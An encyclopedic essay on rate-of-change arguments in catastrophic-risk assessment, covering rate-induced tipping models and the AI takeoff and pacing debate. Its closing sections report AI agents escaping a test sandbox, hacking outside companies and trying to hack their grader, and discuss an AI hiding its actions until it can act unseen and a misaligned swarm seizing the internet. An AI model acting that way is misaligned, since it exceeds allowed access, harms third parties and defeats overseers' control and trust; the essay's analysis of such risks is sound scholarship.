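# Rate-of-change arguments in assessments of catastrophic risk

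## What it means to blame the speed of a change

A rate-of-change argument attributes a catastrophe, or the risk of one, to how fast something changed instead of how much. A climate scientist might hold that a forest could survive three degrees of warming over a thousand years but would die if the same warming came within a century. Someone who works on artificial intelligence might hold that society could adapt to machines far more capable than people if they were developed over fifty years, but not if they were developed over two. The distinction matters for policy because slowing a change reduces the damage caused by its speed, even if the total change stays the same, but only postpones the damage caused by its size.

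A forcing is an outside change that acts on a system, such as meltwater entering an ocean. Its size is the total amount of change, and its speed is the amount of change per unit of time. People easily confuse the two because, over any fixed period, the faster change is also the larger one. A century of warming at twice the rate produces twice the total warming. Finding more damage in that century than in the slower one therefore doesn't show that speed mattered, since the extra warming could explain the difference.

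People who blame the speed of a change may mean different things. They may mean that a fast forcing breaks a system that would survive a slow forcing of the same size. They may mean that the total risk of a transition depends on how fast it happens, without implying that anything breaks at a particular speed. Or they may mean only that the disaster itself was sudden, which by itself is not evidence about the cause.

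### Holding the endpoint fixed

We can test whether speed is to blame for an outcome by varying only the speed of the change, keeping its endpoint fixed, and seeing whether the outcome differs. Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems*, build this test into their definition of a critical rate. They write the forcing as λ(rt), where r sets the speed, so doubling r takes the forcing through the same levels in the same order in half the time. A critical rate is a value of r at which the system shifts to another state while the total change in the forcing stays the same. They call such a shift rate-induced tipping when it happens without the forcing crossing any critical level.

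The same review describes cases that fail the test. Some systems have a critical level of forcing beyond which their original state no longer exists. If the forcing passes that level and stays there, the system collapses however slowly the change was made, and a slower change only delays the collapse.

Ritchie and colleagues give a human example, the English power grid on the night of England's semi-final at the 1990 football World Cup. The grid's operators had prepared for high demand after the match, but they had not planned for extra time and penalties. When the match finally finished, demand rose faster than they could react, and the country came close to a blackout. Ritchie and colleagues attribute this to the speed of the rise rather than its peak. That is plausible, since the operators had prepared for a high peak, but there was no identical evening with a slower rise to compare. Claims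 that blame speed usually face this difficulty, because the same episode seldom happens at two speeds. The slower version has to come from a model, or from another episode that differed in more ways than its speed.

### A system that follows a moving target

In *When and why ecological systems respond to the rate*, Abbott, Heggerud and colleagues (2024) trace rate dependence to the fact that ecological systems cannot respond instantly to outside change. A very small model is enough to show the consequences.

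Suppose a system has a target, the state it would settle into if the outside world held still. The target moves a total distance D at a constant speed r and then stops. The system moves after it with a response time τ, meaning that it closes about 63 percent of any gap in τ years if the target stays put. While the target moves, it opens the gap at speed r and the system closes it at a speed equal to the lag divided by τ. Starting from no lag at all, the lag after t years is rτ(1 − e^(−t/τ)). It keeps growing until the target stops, at time D/r, so

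peak lag = rτ(1 − e^(−D/(rτ))).

The system fails if the lag ever exceeds some margin.

Suppose the response time is 10 years, the margin is 1 and the distance is 3. At a speed of 0.05 a year, the move takes 60 years and the lag levels off at 0.5, which is within the margin, so the system is safe. At 0.2 a year, the move takes 15 years and the lag peaks at about 1.55, which exceeds the margin, so the system fails. It is right to blame the speed here because both moves have the same endpoint and only the faster one causes failure. The system fails at speeds above about 0.106 a year, at which the move takes about 28 years.

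If the distance were only 0.8, no speed would cause a failure, because even an instant jump would produce a lag of 0.8, which is inside the margin.

| Distance | Speed (per year) | Response time (years) | Peak lag | Outcome with a margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.50 | safe |
| 3 | 0.2 | 10 | 1.55 | fails |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 | safe |
| 3 | 0.05 | 40 | 1.55 | fails |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.66 | safe |
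| 0.8 | instant jump | 10 | 0.80 | safe |

Speed matters here only relative to response time, because the formula contains r only as the product rτ. A speed of 0.2 a year is ruinous for a system that needs ten years to adjust and harmless for one that needs two. The claim that a change is "fast" is therefore incomplete without a statement of what has to keep up with it. Speed also matters only once the size of the change exceeds the margin, and the more it exceeds the margin, the lower the speed the system can tolerate. For a change of size 1.2, the system can tolerate speeds up to about 0.32 a year, compared with 0.106 for a change of size 3.

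The model understates the risk in one respect. It lets the system follow its target anywhere, so any speed below 0.1 a year is safe, however far the target goes. Real systems may have a critical level past which there is nothing left to follow. If the model included one, changes smaller than the margin would be harmless at any speed, changes beyond the critical level would be harmful at every speed, and speed would decide the outcome only in between. Ritchie and colleagues find the same pattern in their simplest model when the forcing rises and stays up, and the critical rate falls as the total change grows.

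Evolutionary biology has a well-studied counterpart. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) reviews models in which the target is the trait value that natural selection currently favours. When a changing climate shifts this optimum steadily, the population evolves after it. Selection strengthens as the population falls further behind, until the population evolves as fast as the optimum moves and trails it at a constant distance. The faster the environment changes, the longer this distance is. Above some speed the average individual leaves less than one offspring, and the population dies out. Populations with more heritable variation can follow faster, much as a shorter response time helps in the small model. If the optimum jumps once and then stops, survival depends on the size of the jump rather than the speed of change. Evolution can then rescue the population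 only if it starts out large enough and not too far from the new optimum.

In *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025) estimate how fast a change populations can tolerate. They simulated about 120,000 populations, taking values for heritability and other parameters from studies of wild species. They moved the optimum trait value steadily until each population died out or had lasted 240,000 generations, which about 5 percent did. They conclude that populations typical of the wild can sustain a change of no more than 2 to 4 percent of a trait's standard deviation per generation, well below the 10 percent that earlier theory had suggested. Because this limit is per generation, the same warming per decade is harder on species that breed slowly, and Pagel et al. single out those with generations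 longer than about four years.

The simulations did not hold the endpoint fixed, because the optimum never stopped moving, but the result is still evidence that speed matters. The survivors followed an optimum that moved by a median of 3 percent of a standard deviation per generation, or about 7,000 standard deviations over the whole run. Half of all the populations died out within 141 generations, usually after their optima had moved a tiny fraction of that distance. Speed does not explain the whole difference, though, because the survivors also had about twice the usual supply of new mutations.

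Field biologists can use the same reasoning before an extinction occurs. *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* compares the actual lag of animal populations with a critical lag, at which a population only just replaces itself.

### Adding up the risk of a journey

In the small model a system either fails or survives, but for most catastrophes nobody knows the margin, so people use probabilities instead. The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Added up over time, it gives the cumulative risk, and a cumulative risk H corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of AI regulation, Gan (2026) gives the example of a hazard rate of 1 percent a month for a year, which adds up to 0.12 and makes the probability about 11 percent.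 The probability is slightly below 12 percent because a catastrophe can happen in a later month only if none happened earlier. The difference is greater for larger totals, and a cumulative risk of about 1.4 corresponds to a probability of 75 percent.

In this accounting, speed also matters because it shortens the period of danger, which can make a faster change safer. Suppose a dangerous stretch takes 24 months at a hazard rate of 1 percent a month. The cumulative risk is 0.24, or a 21 percent chance of catastrophe. If the same stretch takes 12 months at the same hazard rate, the chance falls to 11 percent. But going faster may itself raise the hazard rate. If doubling the speed doubles the hazard rate, the two effects cancel and the chance stays at 21 percent. If doubling the speed quadruples the hazard rate, the chance rises to 38 percent. Going faster therefore increases the total risk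 from this hazard only if the hazard rate rises more than in proportion to the speed. Some danger may also attach to each step forward, however long the step takes. Gan includes a hazard of this kind for every gain in AI capability, and changing the pace does not affect it.

Both effects can occur in one system, and an assessment that considers only lag or only exposure can recommend the wrong speed. Suppose the target in the earlier example, which moves a distance of 3, also comes with an unrelated danger of 1 percent a year for as long as the move lasts. At 0.05 a year the system keeps up, but it is exposed for 60 years and has a 45 percent chance of meeting the other danger. At 0.2 a year the exposure lasts only 15 years and the chance falls to 14 percent, but the system fails because it cannot keep up. The total risk is lowest, at about 25 percent, when the target moves at just under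 0.106 a year.

### Fast causes and fast responses

An abrupt transition is a fast change in the system's own state, whether the forcing was fast or slow. The standard definitions in climate science describe this kind of change. The National Research Council's *Abrupt Climate Change* (2002) defines abrupt climate change technically as a shift that occurs when the climate crosses a threshold, at a pace set by the climate itself and faster than the cause. The cause may even be too small to detect. The IPCC's *Annex VII Glossary* (2021) calls a change abrupt when it is much faster than the changes typical of the system's history, regardless of how fast the cause changed.

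The National Research Council uses a mechanical analogy in which a ball rests in one of two cups on a curved track balanced on a pivot. If one arm of the track is pressed down slightly, the ball rattles about but stays in its cup. If the arm is pressed further, the ball rolls over the middle into the other cup and stays there after the arm is released. Even if the arm is lowered by only a hair's breadth a day, the ball still crosses all at once on the last day. A hard enough blow might also knock the ball off the track altogether. But someone who saw only the ball roll suddenly into the other cup couldn't tell whether the arm had been pressed slowly or quickly.

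Some of the confusion comes from a second definition in the same report, meant for public discussion, under which a change is abrupt if it comes so rapidly and unexpectedly that people or ecosystems have difficulty adapting. Speed is again a cause under this definition, but it acts on a different system. If an ocean current collapses within decades after a slow trickle of meltwater, the collapse is a fast response by the ocean and a fast forcing on the farms that depended on the current's warmth. Slowing the meltwater might do nothing to slow the farms' loss of that warmth.

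### Who argues from speed today

Climate scientists are now actively researching the claim that speed alone can tip a system. The usual warning signs are uninformative when the forcing changes quickly, so Ritchie, Kachhara and Ashwin (2026), in *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping*, look for others in a simplified model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm surface water north and cold deep water south. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) treats fast change as a pressing case on the grounds that the climate is probably changing faster than ecosystems can recover.

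With AI, the more common worry is that protection cannot keep up with fast change. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, Amodei called for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capability advances without stopping it (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In this case, safety research and government are the follower in the small model, and AI capability sets the target.

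Others draw the opposite conclusion, that going faster lowers total risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) observe that stagnation is not safe once any risky technology exists. They conclude that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may well be high.

The remaining position is that size matters more than speed. In climate science, it rests on the claim that some critical levels are dangerous to pass at any pace. Some people in the AI debate hold this position too. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto lists the reactions to Amodei's essay, including the view that pacing is nowhere near enough and that the technology has to stop entirely.

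## The case that fast change can tip a system that slow change would spare

The most precise argument from speed comes from a group of mathematicians and climate scientists, most of them at the University of Exeter and University College Cork. Its main proponents are Peter Ashwin, Sebastian Wieczorek, Peter Cox and Paul Ritchie. They argue that a fast change can push a system into a different state even though the system could have withstood every level of forcing along the way. Wieczorek (2013), in *Rate-Induced Tipping Points*, pointed out that some systems have critical rates of change but no critical levels of forcing.

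Ritchie and colleagues also argue that human activity now changes the conditions around many systems so quickly that the speed of change arguably matters more than the level reached. They conclude that controlling the speed of a forcing is as important as controlling where it stops. When their review appeared, Ritchie complained in University College Cork's *Rate of change in climate as dangerous as reaching critical warming levels* (2023) that the latest IPCC assessment had not identified the rate of warming as a key risk factor for tipping points.

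### Three ways to tip

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) classifies tipping by its cause. A system may tip because the forcing reaches a critical level at which the stable state disappears or becomes unstable. It may tip because random noise carries it out of its basin of attraction, the set of states from which it returns to a given stable state. Or it may tip because the forcing changes too quickly, so that the stable state survives throughout but moves faster than the system can follow.

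A simple model of the Earth's temperature illustrates all three. The model treats the planet as a single layer of ocean warmed by the sun. Ice reflects sunlight, so below a threshold temperature the planet keeps cooling until ice covers it. If the sun slowly dims, the warm state eventually disappears and the planet freezes. If the sun stays constant but the temperature fluctuates at random, a run of cold fluctuations can push it below the threshold.

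To produce rate-induced tipping, Ashwin and colleagues gradually changed how strongly the planet's reflectivity depends on its temperature. With their numbers, this moves the warm state from about 18 °C to about 30 °C and the threshold from about 8 °C to about 20 °C. A stable warm state exists throughout. When the middle four-fifths of the shift took about 24 years, the planet's temperature fell behind the warm state and then caught up, but at about 23 years the planet froze, because the threshold overtook its temperature before the ocean had warmed enough. The same change would have warmed the planet by 12 °C if it had come slowly.

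### The simplest case

A single equation is enough to derive a critical rate. Ashwin and colleagues take a system whose state x obeys

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ,

where λ is the forcing and μ is a fixed positive number. Suppose first that λ stays constant. The right-hand side is zero at x = −λ − √μ and at x = −λ + √μ. Between these two points it is negative, so x falls back to the lower one, which is the stable state. Above the upper point it is positive and growing, so x runs away. The upper point is therefore the threshold. Changing λ slides both points along together and always leaves them 2√μ apart, so no value of λ removes the stable state and the system has no critical level.

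Now let λ rise at a constant speed r. Write y = x + λ, which measures where the system is relative to the moving stable state and threshold. The stable state is always at y = −√μ and the threshold at y = √μ. Since dy/dt is dx/dt plus r,

dy/dt = y² − (μ − r).

If r is less than μ, the right-hand side is zero at y = −√(μ − r). A system that starts in its stable state settles there and trails the moving stable state by a constant distance of √μ − √(μ − r). If r is greater than μ, the right-hand side is positive for every value of y, so the system passes the threshold and y grows without limit. A system that starts in its stable state therefore tips exactly when r exceeds μ.

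The critical rate is μ because that is the fastest the system can move back toward its stable state. Between the stable state and the threshold, it moves back at a speed of μ − y², which peaks halfway between them and falls to zero at the threshold. Past the halfway point, the system recovers more slowly the further behind it gets. In the previous section's lag model, the speed of recovery instead keeps growing with the lag. With the same response time near the stable state and a margin of 2√μ, that model would put the critical rate at 4μ, four times too high.

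The critical rate also depends on where the system starts. If it starts beyond the halfway point to the threshold, the critical rate falls to μ − y₀², where y₀ is the starting value of y. For example, if an earlier disturbance has left the system three-quarters of the way to the threshold, the critical rate is 0.75μ.

So far the forcing has risen without end. Suppose instead that it stops after a total shift of Δ. As long as the system is between the stable state and the threshold, it moves back towards the stable state. Its lag can therefore never exceed Δ, which is what the lag would be if the system had not moved at all. If Δ is no more than 2√μ, the system never passes the threshold, however fast the shift. If Δ is larger, an instant jump would leave the system beyond the threshold, and so would a fast enough shift.

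We can also work out how fast that is. At a constant speed r above μ, solving the equation for y gives the time the system takes to drift from the stable state to the threshold. The system tips if the forcing is still rising at that time, which happens when

Δ > (2r/√(r − μ)) · arctan √(μ/(r − μ)).

| Speed of the forcing (μ = 1) | Smallest shift that tips the system |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | none |
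| 1.1 | 8.8 |
| 1.25 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| instant jump | 2 |

As in the lag model, a change has to be both large enough and fast enough to do harm. A shift of 3.1, for example, is safe at any speed up to 2.

### A general test

The requirement on size has a general version, which Ritchie and colleagues call threshold instability. It is met when the system's resting state at the initial level of forcing lies on the wrong side of the threshold at the final level. A fast enough shift between the two levels will then tip the system. When the threshold is the edge of a basin of attraction, the same condition is called basin instability. In the equation above, the condition is Δ > 2√μ. The model planet also meets it, since it rested at about 18 °C and the threshold ended at about 20 °C.

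Mathematicians have proved that if a system has threshold instability, some path of the forcing will cause rate-induced tipping. In the examples Ritchie and colleagues studied, threshold instability also appears to be necessary for such tipping. Testing for it is useful because it requires examining the system only at two levels of forcing, without simulating the change between them. But the test doesn't reveal the critical rate, which also depends on how the forcing moves between those levels.

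One example is a model of plants and the herbivores that eat them. The herbivores feed poorly in dense vegetation, so they can starve when plants grow faster than they are eaten. Conditions then change so that plant growth rises by a fifth and herbivore deaths rise by less than 3 percent, about half the change needed to reach a critical level. Herbivore numbers rise slightly if this change happens slowly, but the herbivores die out if it happens about three times as fast.

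Quickly reversing a forcing to avoid a critical level can itself tip a system. Ritchie and colleagues show that this can happen through rate-induced tipping on the way back, which they call return tipping. But even in this group's own models, faster change is not always worse. When the forcing rises and then returns, a system may have as many as three critical rates. A very slow excursion past a critical level tips the system, a somewhat faster one may be brief enough to spare it, a still faster one may tip it on the return, and an extremely fast one may end before the system has time to react.

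### The compost bomb

The group's best-known example is the compost-bomb instability. Catherine Luke and Peter Cox gave it that name after finding that sufficiently fast warming causes an explosive release of carbon in a simple model of peat soil. Wieczorek, Ashwin and colleagues then explained in *Excitability in ramped systems* (2010) why the release depends on the speed of warming.

The model tracks the soil's temperature and its stock of carbon. Dead plants add about 1 kilogram of carbon per square metre each year. Microbes break the carbon down, and they work 2.5 times as fast for every 10 °C of warming. This gives off heat, as in a garden compost heap. The soil loses heat to the air faster when the temperature difference between them is larger.

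If the air temperature stays constant, the soil settles into a balance in which microbes break down carbon as fast as plants supply it. In that balance, the microbes give off the same amount of heat at any air temperature, which in the model keeps the soil about 8 °C warmer than the air. A warmer climate mainly reduces the amount of carbon in the soil, because decomposition is faster. Warming of 10 °C eventually reduces it by 60 percent. Each air temperature has exactly one such balance, and it is always stable.

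Under slow warming, the soil stays close to equilibrium because its surplus carbon decomposes gradually. Fast warming speeds up the microbes while the soil still holds the carbon it accumulated in a colder climate, so they give off more heat than they would at any equilibrium. This heat warms the soil further, which speeds them up again. If the carbon does not run down soon enough, the microbes produce heat faster than it can escape, and the temperature runs away. The soil cools only after it has lost much of its carbon, which then slowly builds up again.

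Speed matters because the stock of carbon takes decades to adjust. Wieczorek and colleagues calculate a critical rate of about 0.08 °C a year, or 8 °C a century, for soil that starts under air at 0 °C. For soil that starts 10 °C colder, their formula gives only about 0.03 °C a year, because carbon decomposes more slowly in the cold and the surplus carbon lasts longer. This is worrying because much of the world's peat lies in the far north, where warming is about twice as fast as the global average. Wieczorek and colleagues put the carbon in peatlands at 400 to 1,000 billion tonnes, comparable to the amount in the atmosphere.

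The runaway also requires the soil to retain its heat. Luke says in *Soil microbes define dangerous rates of climate change* (2010), a University of Exeter announcement, that the runaway is most likely in drying organic soils under an insulating layer of lichen or moss.

The original model is flawed because its microbes stay active however hot the soil becomes. O'Sullivan, Mulchrone and Wieczorek (2022), in *Rate-Induced Tipping to Metastable Zombie Fires*, corrected this by letting the microbes die off above a set temperature. They then ran the model with weather based on records from Cherskii in northern Siberia. A summer heatwave in the tenth year sent the soil into a hot state, near the temperature at which the microbes die. The soil stayed there for more than a decade, releasing most of its carbon, and took over a century to recover.

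O'Sullivan and colleagues suggest that microbes overheating the peat are a main cause of "zombie fires", which vanish from the surface of peatlands, smoulder underground through the winter and reappear in spring. The usual explanation is that surface wildfires start them. Zombie fires could exist under either explanation, so their existence is not evidence for the new one over the usual one, and the new one is still a hypothesis drawn from a model. Wieczorek and colleagues cite the Russian peat fires of 2010 as evidence that peat is unstable in hot, dry weather, but such weather makes peat easier to burn whether or not microbes are overheating it.

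### Power grids and daisies

The group's everyday example is the near-blackout during the 1990 World Cup. Hassan Alkhayuon, a co-author of the 2023 review, told University College Cork that the surge in electricity demand was equivalent to turning on a million kettles at once.

The review also includes a model of a small grid with two generators. When demand rises slowly, the voltage adjusts. When demand rises between the same two levels much faster, the voltage collapses to zero, although demand never reaches a critical level. Lowering demand again can prevent the collapse if it happens soon enough. Of the three reversals that Ritchie and colleagues tried, the slowest came too late to prevent a blackout, the middle one limited the damage to a temporary drop in voltage, and the fastest caused no noticeable disruption.

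The model and the match support the same idea through different mechanisms. In the model, the voltage fails to keep up because of the physics of the grid. In 1990, the controllers needed time to react, and the model does not include them. The match is therefore better evidence that organisations have response times than that the English grid was close to the kind of collapse in the model.

Arnscheidt and Alkhayuon (2025), in *Rate-induced biosphere collapse in the Daisyworld model*, found rate-induced tipping in Daisyworld, one of the best-known thought experiments in Earth science. Andrew Watson and James Lovelock introduced it in 1983 to show how life might regulate a planet's temperature. Daisyworld is a planet where only black and white daisies grow. Black daisies spread when the sun is dim and warm the planet by absorbing more sunlight, while white daisies take over when the sun is bright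 and cool it by reflecting sunlight. The daisies can therefore survive over a wide range of sunlight.

The daisies can regulate the planet's temperature only as fast as one colour can replace the other. If the sunlight changes too quickly, the planet still has the mix of daisies that suited the old sunlight, and both kinds die out. This happens even when daisies could have survived indefinitely at every level of sunlight along the way. Arnscheidt and Alkhayuon point out that researchers had studied the model for four decades without reporting this, and they suspect that similar tests of other familiar models would yield similar results.

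Rate-induced tipping may well be common in models. It requires only a stable state that moves and a threshold that moves past the state's earlier position, and many models have both. It is harder to establish whether real systems commonly tip this way, because that depends on how their critical rates compare with the rates of change they face.

### From models to real systems

Most of the evidence so far comes from models, many of them very simple. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that their models are good for showing what kinds of behaviour can occur but not for predicting when, and they call for tests with more realistic models and forcing.

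Few researchers have tried to fit such models to real data. *Rate-induced tipping in a solvable model with the Allee effect* (Yoshioka, 2026) presents a model in which a population shrinks once it falls below a moving threshold. Yoshioka used it to reproduce the rise and fall in membership of Japan's inland fisheries cooperatives between 1963 and 2023. He offers this as a proof of concept, and it is only that, because there is no slower version of the same history to compare it with.

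Estimating a critical rate for a real system is difficult even when the theory applies, because the rate depends on the system's starting point and the whole path of the forcing. If the forcing speeds up and slows down, past speeds still affect the current lag, so the lag can't be worked out from the present speed alone. According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, existing methods mostly deal with systems that would stay steady if the forcing were constant, and the best-developed methods also assume that the forcing levels off. Neither assumption suits an ecosystem whose populations rise and fall while the climate keeps changing.

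A system that cycles or behaves chaotically may have no single critical rate. According to the same review, whether such a system tips can depend on where it is in its motion when the change arrives, so the same speed of change can tip it from some starting points but not others. For chaotic systems, the review describes a probability of tipping at each speed as more accurate than a single limit.

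*Fractals in rate-induced tipping* (Wang, Zheng and Altmann, 2026) shows that the boundary between safe and unsafe speeds of change can be irregular. In one simple system, every speed below about 0.771 was safe and every speed above about 1.073 caused tipping. Between the two, safe and unsafe speeds alternated in a fractal pattern, which stays intricate at every scale. Two speeds near 0.962 that differed by only one part in a billion had opposite outcomes. In this range the system behaves chaotically for a while before it either recovers or tips, and a minute difference in speed can change the outcome.

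This undermines precise prediction more than it undermines caution. Wang and colleagues still find a lowest critical rate, below which the system always keeps up. Someone who wanted to be safe could stay below that rate and ignore the pattern above it. But in their system it is more than a quarter lower than the rate above which tipping is certain, so a policy-maker who had seen the system survive a rate of 0.9 could not conclude that 0.8 was safe.

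When a system is subject to random noise, a critical rate marks where tipping becomes likely, and some risk remains even below the lowest critical rate. Deeley, Ashwin and Feudel (2026), in *Quantifying combined rate- and noise-induced transitions in a multiscale system*, studied a model related to the firing of nerve cells, in which tipping is a long but temporary excursion. They changed the forcing more slowly than the critical rate and added weak noise. This made the system exponentially more likely to tip than noise alone did, because the changing forcing brought the system and its threshold closer together. Noise could also prevent tipping at speeds that would otherwise have caused it.

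### Warning signs

Researchers looking for signs that a system is close to tipping usually rely on a slowdown in its recovery from small disturbances. As the system nears a critical level, it takes longer to return to its stable state. Its fluctuations grow larger, and each measurement resembles the previous one more closely. The standard indicators of these two changes are variance and autocorrelation.

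Rate-induced tipping need not produce the standard early-warning indicators, because the stable state may remain just as stable throughout. Ashwin and colleagues warned in 2011 that there was no reason to expect these indicators to work, except in simple cases with steady forcing. In those cases, such as the equation above, recovery weakens as the speed approaches its critical value. In *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015), Paul Ritchie and Jan Sieber added noise to a simple model of rate-induced tipping and found that the indicators did rise, but with a delay.

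Some newer methods also track changes in the forcing. *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping* (Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that fits a simplified description of how a system evolves as its forcing changes, then measures how badly the description fits. The fit should worsen when the system stops keeping up with its moving stable state. In the paper's tests of rate-induced tipping, variance and autocorrelation rose whether or not a run tipped, while the new measure rose much more in runs that tipped. It also separated tipping from non-tipping runs in simulations of the Atlantic overturning circulation.

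This is a real advance, but it is far from a working warning system. The method needs records of both the system and the relevant forcing, so someone must already know which outside change matters. Nathaniel and colleagues also note that the fit can worsen for reasons unrelated to a growing lag, including random fluctuations. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* reports that many ecosystems lack the long, detailed records that warning methods require.

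Warnings may be shortest when one system tips another. In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) consider a slow system that is forced very slowly past its tipping point and then forces a faster system. Before the slow system starts to collapse, past trends give little indication of how quickly conditions for the faster one will soon change. Useful warnings for the faster system are typically limited to about the time the slow system takes to collapse, even if the original forcing took far longer to build up.

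A late warning can still be useful. Some ecosystems move slowly even after passing a tipping point, and according to the ecological review, relatively quick action could still bring them back. The review gives coral reefs as an example.

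## The case that AI safeguards and institutions cannot keep up

In the argument about AI, people fall behind, whereas in the previous section's models something physical does, such as a layer of ocean or a stock of carbon in the soil. Safety researchers need time to understand a new model, legislators to pass a law, and workers to find new jobs. AI may shorten some of these response times, but not all of them.

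### How the worry developed

The worry predates computers: *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) quotes the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1872 that he feared how rapidly machines were turning into something else, not any machine that existed at the time.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good gave a reason to expect machines to improve at an increasing pace. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, opens *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with the passage. But Good thought human survival depended on building such a machine early, though he added that it must be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

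In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, as central to the danger from AI. He distinguished a slow takeoff, lasting decades or centuries, from a moderate one of months or years and a fast one of minutes, hours or days. A slow takeoff would give people time to adapt. In a fast one, they might notice nothing unusual until they had already lost, so their fate would depend on preparations made beforehand.

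*Superintelligence 6*, a guide to part of Bostrom's book, also sets out his formula for the pace of takeoff. The rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals the effort going into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Progress accelerates if the AI supplies more and more of the effort and the difficulty rises more slowly than the effort does.

Whether I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would happen is an empirical question. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) find that for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in computing power or the number of human researchers, a 1 percent improvement in the efficiency of AI algorithms would have to raise the pace of further improvement by more than 1 percent. Machines that can design better machines therefore might not cause an explosion, because new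 ideas may become harder to find, or research may have to wait for people, chips or data.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that takeoff would probably be gradual. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build slightly worse AI first, and that AI will already transform the world. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is still extremely fast, since an economy that grows by 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double. The word "slow" has misled so many readers that *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* recommends the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

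A smooth takeoff might be safer if weaker systems caused smaller accidents first and people learned from them, but Yudkowsky doubted both conditions in a debate with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He argued that smooth progress in the technology need not produce smooth effects. For example, an AI that could hide only 95 percent of what it was doing would have a reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting. He also thought people might not respond to warnings, citing the Covid pandemic, when regulators kept to their usual leisurely pace and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had enough vaccine for themselves.

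### The argument in 2026

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that society and safety research might struggle to keep pace with AI, and suggested that a global slowdown would probably be good, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applies the argument to law in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He points out that Congress can take several years to act, while AI models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Acting earlier is also difficult, because people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Amodei says this is why Anthropic at first supported little more than transparency rules. In 2023 and 2024 nobody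 knew what form the risks would take, so detailed laws might have missed the most important ones. Faster progress makes the dilemma worse because it leaves less time between seeing a risk clearly and having to deal with it.

Governments may also be slow to notice what has changed. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues warn in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI emerges in the late 2020s. They add that much of the preparation they recommend may come too late if the shortest forecasts are right.

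On July 21, OpenAI revealed an accident that gave the argument a concrete example. Its AI agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. Altman later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to harden itself against new capabilities.

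A week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories write that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capability could then accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They say society may need to buy time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole field. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but do not ask anyone to slow down now.

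Willison (2026) reports that the letter had 1,324 signatures by early August. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed it. According to a first-day count, almost 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with about 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. The letter is good evidence that many senior people who see unreleased models are worried about acceleration, but it provides little evidence of what most of their colleagues think.

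Micah Carroll of OpenAI, one of the signatories, wrote that new models significantly raise the stakes of misuse and misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend) every couple of weeks. Carroll worried that work on reducing these risks may not keep up. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter was too mild and doubted that security measures could constrain a self-improving superintelligence at all. If Soares is right, buying time to develop such measures would only postpone the disaster.

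### Amodei's two reasons

In September, Amodei went further than the letter and called for an immediate slowdown. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. His second was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

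Only the first of these reasons is directly about speed. The incident was a failure of control at one level of capability, and it might have happened just as easily if OpenAI had taken ten years to reach that level. It supports an argument from speed only when combined with the forecast that capability will grow faster than developers can fix the problem. If progress were slower, developers would have more time to find out what went wrong before they faced a more dangerous swarm.

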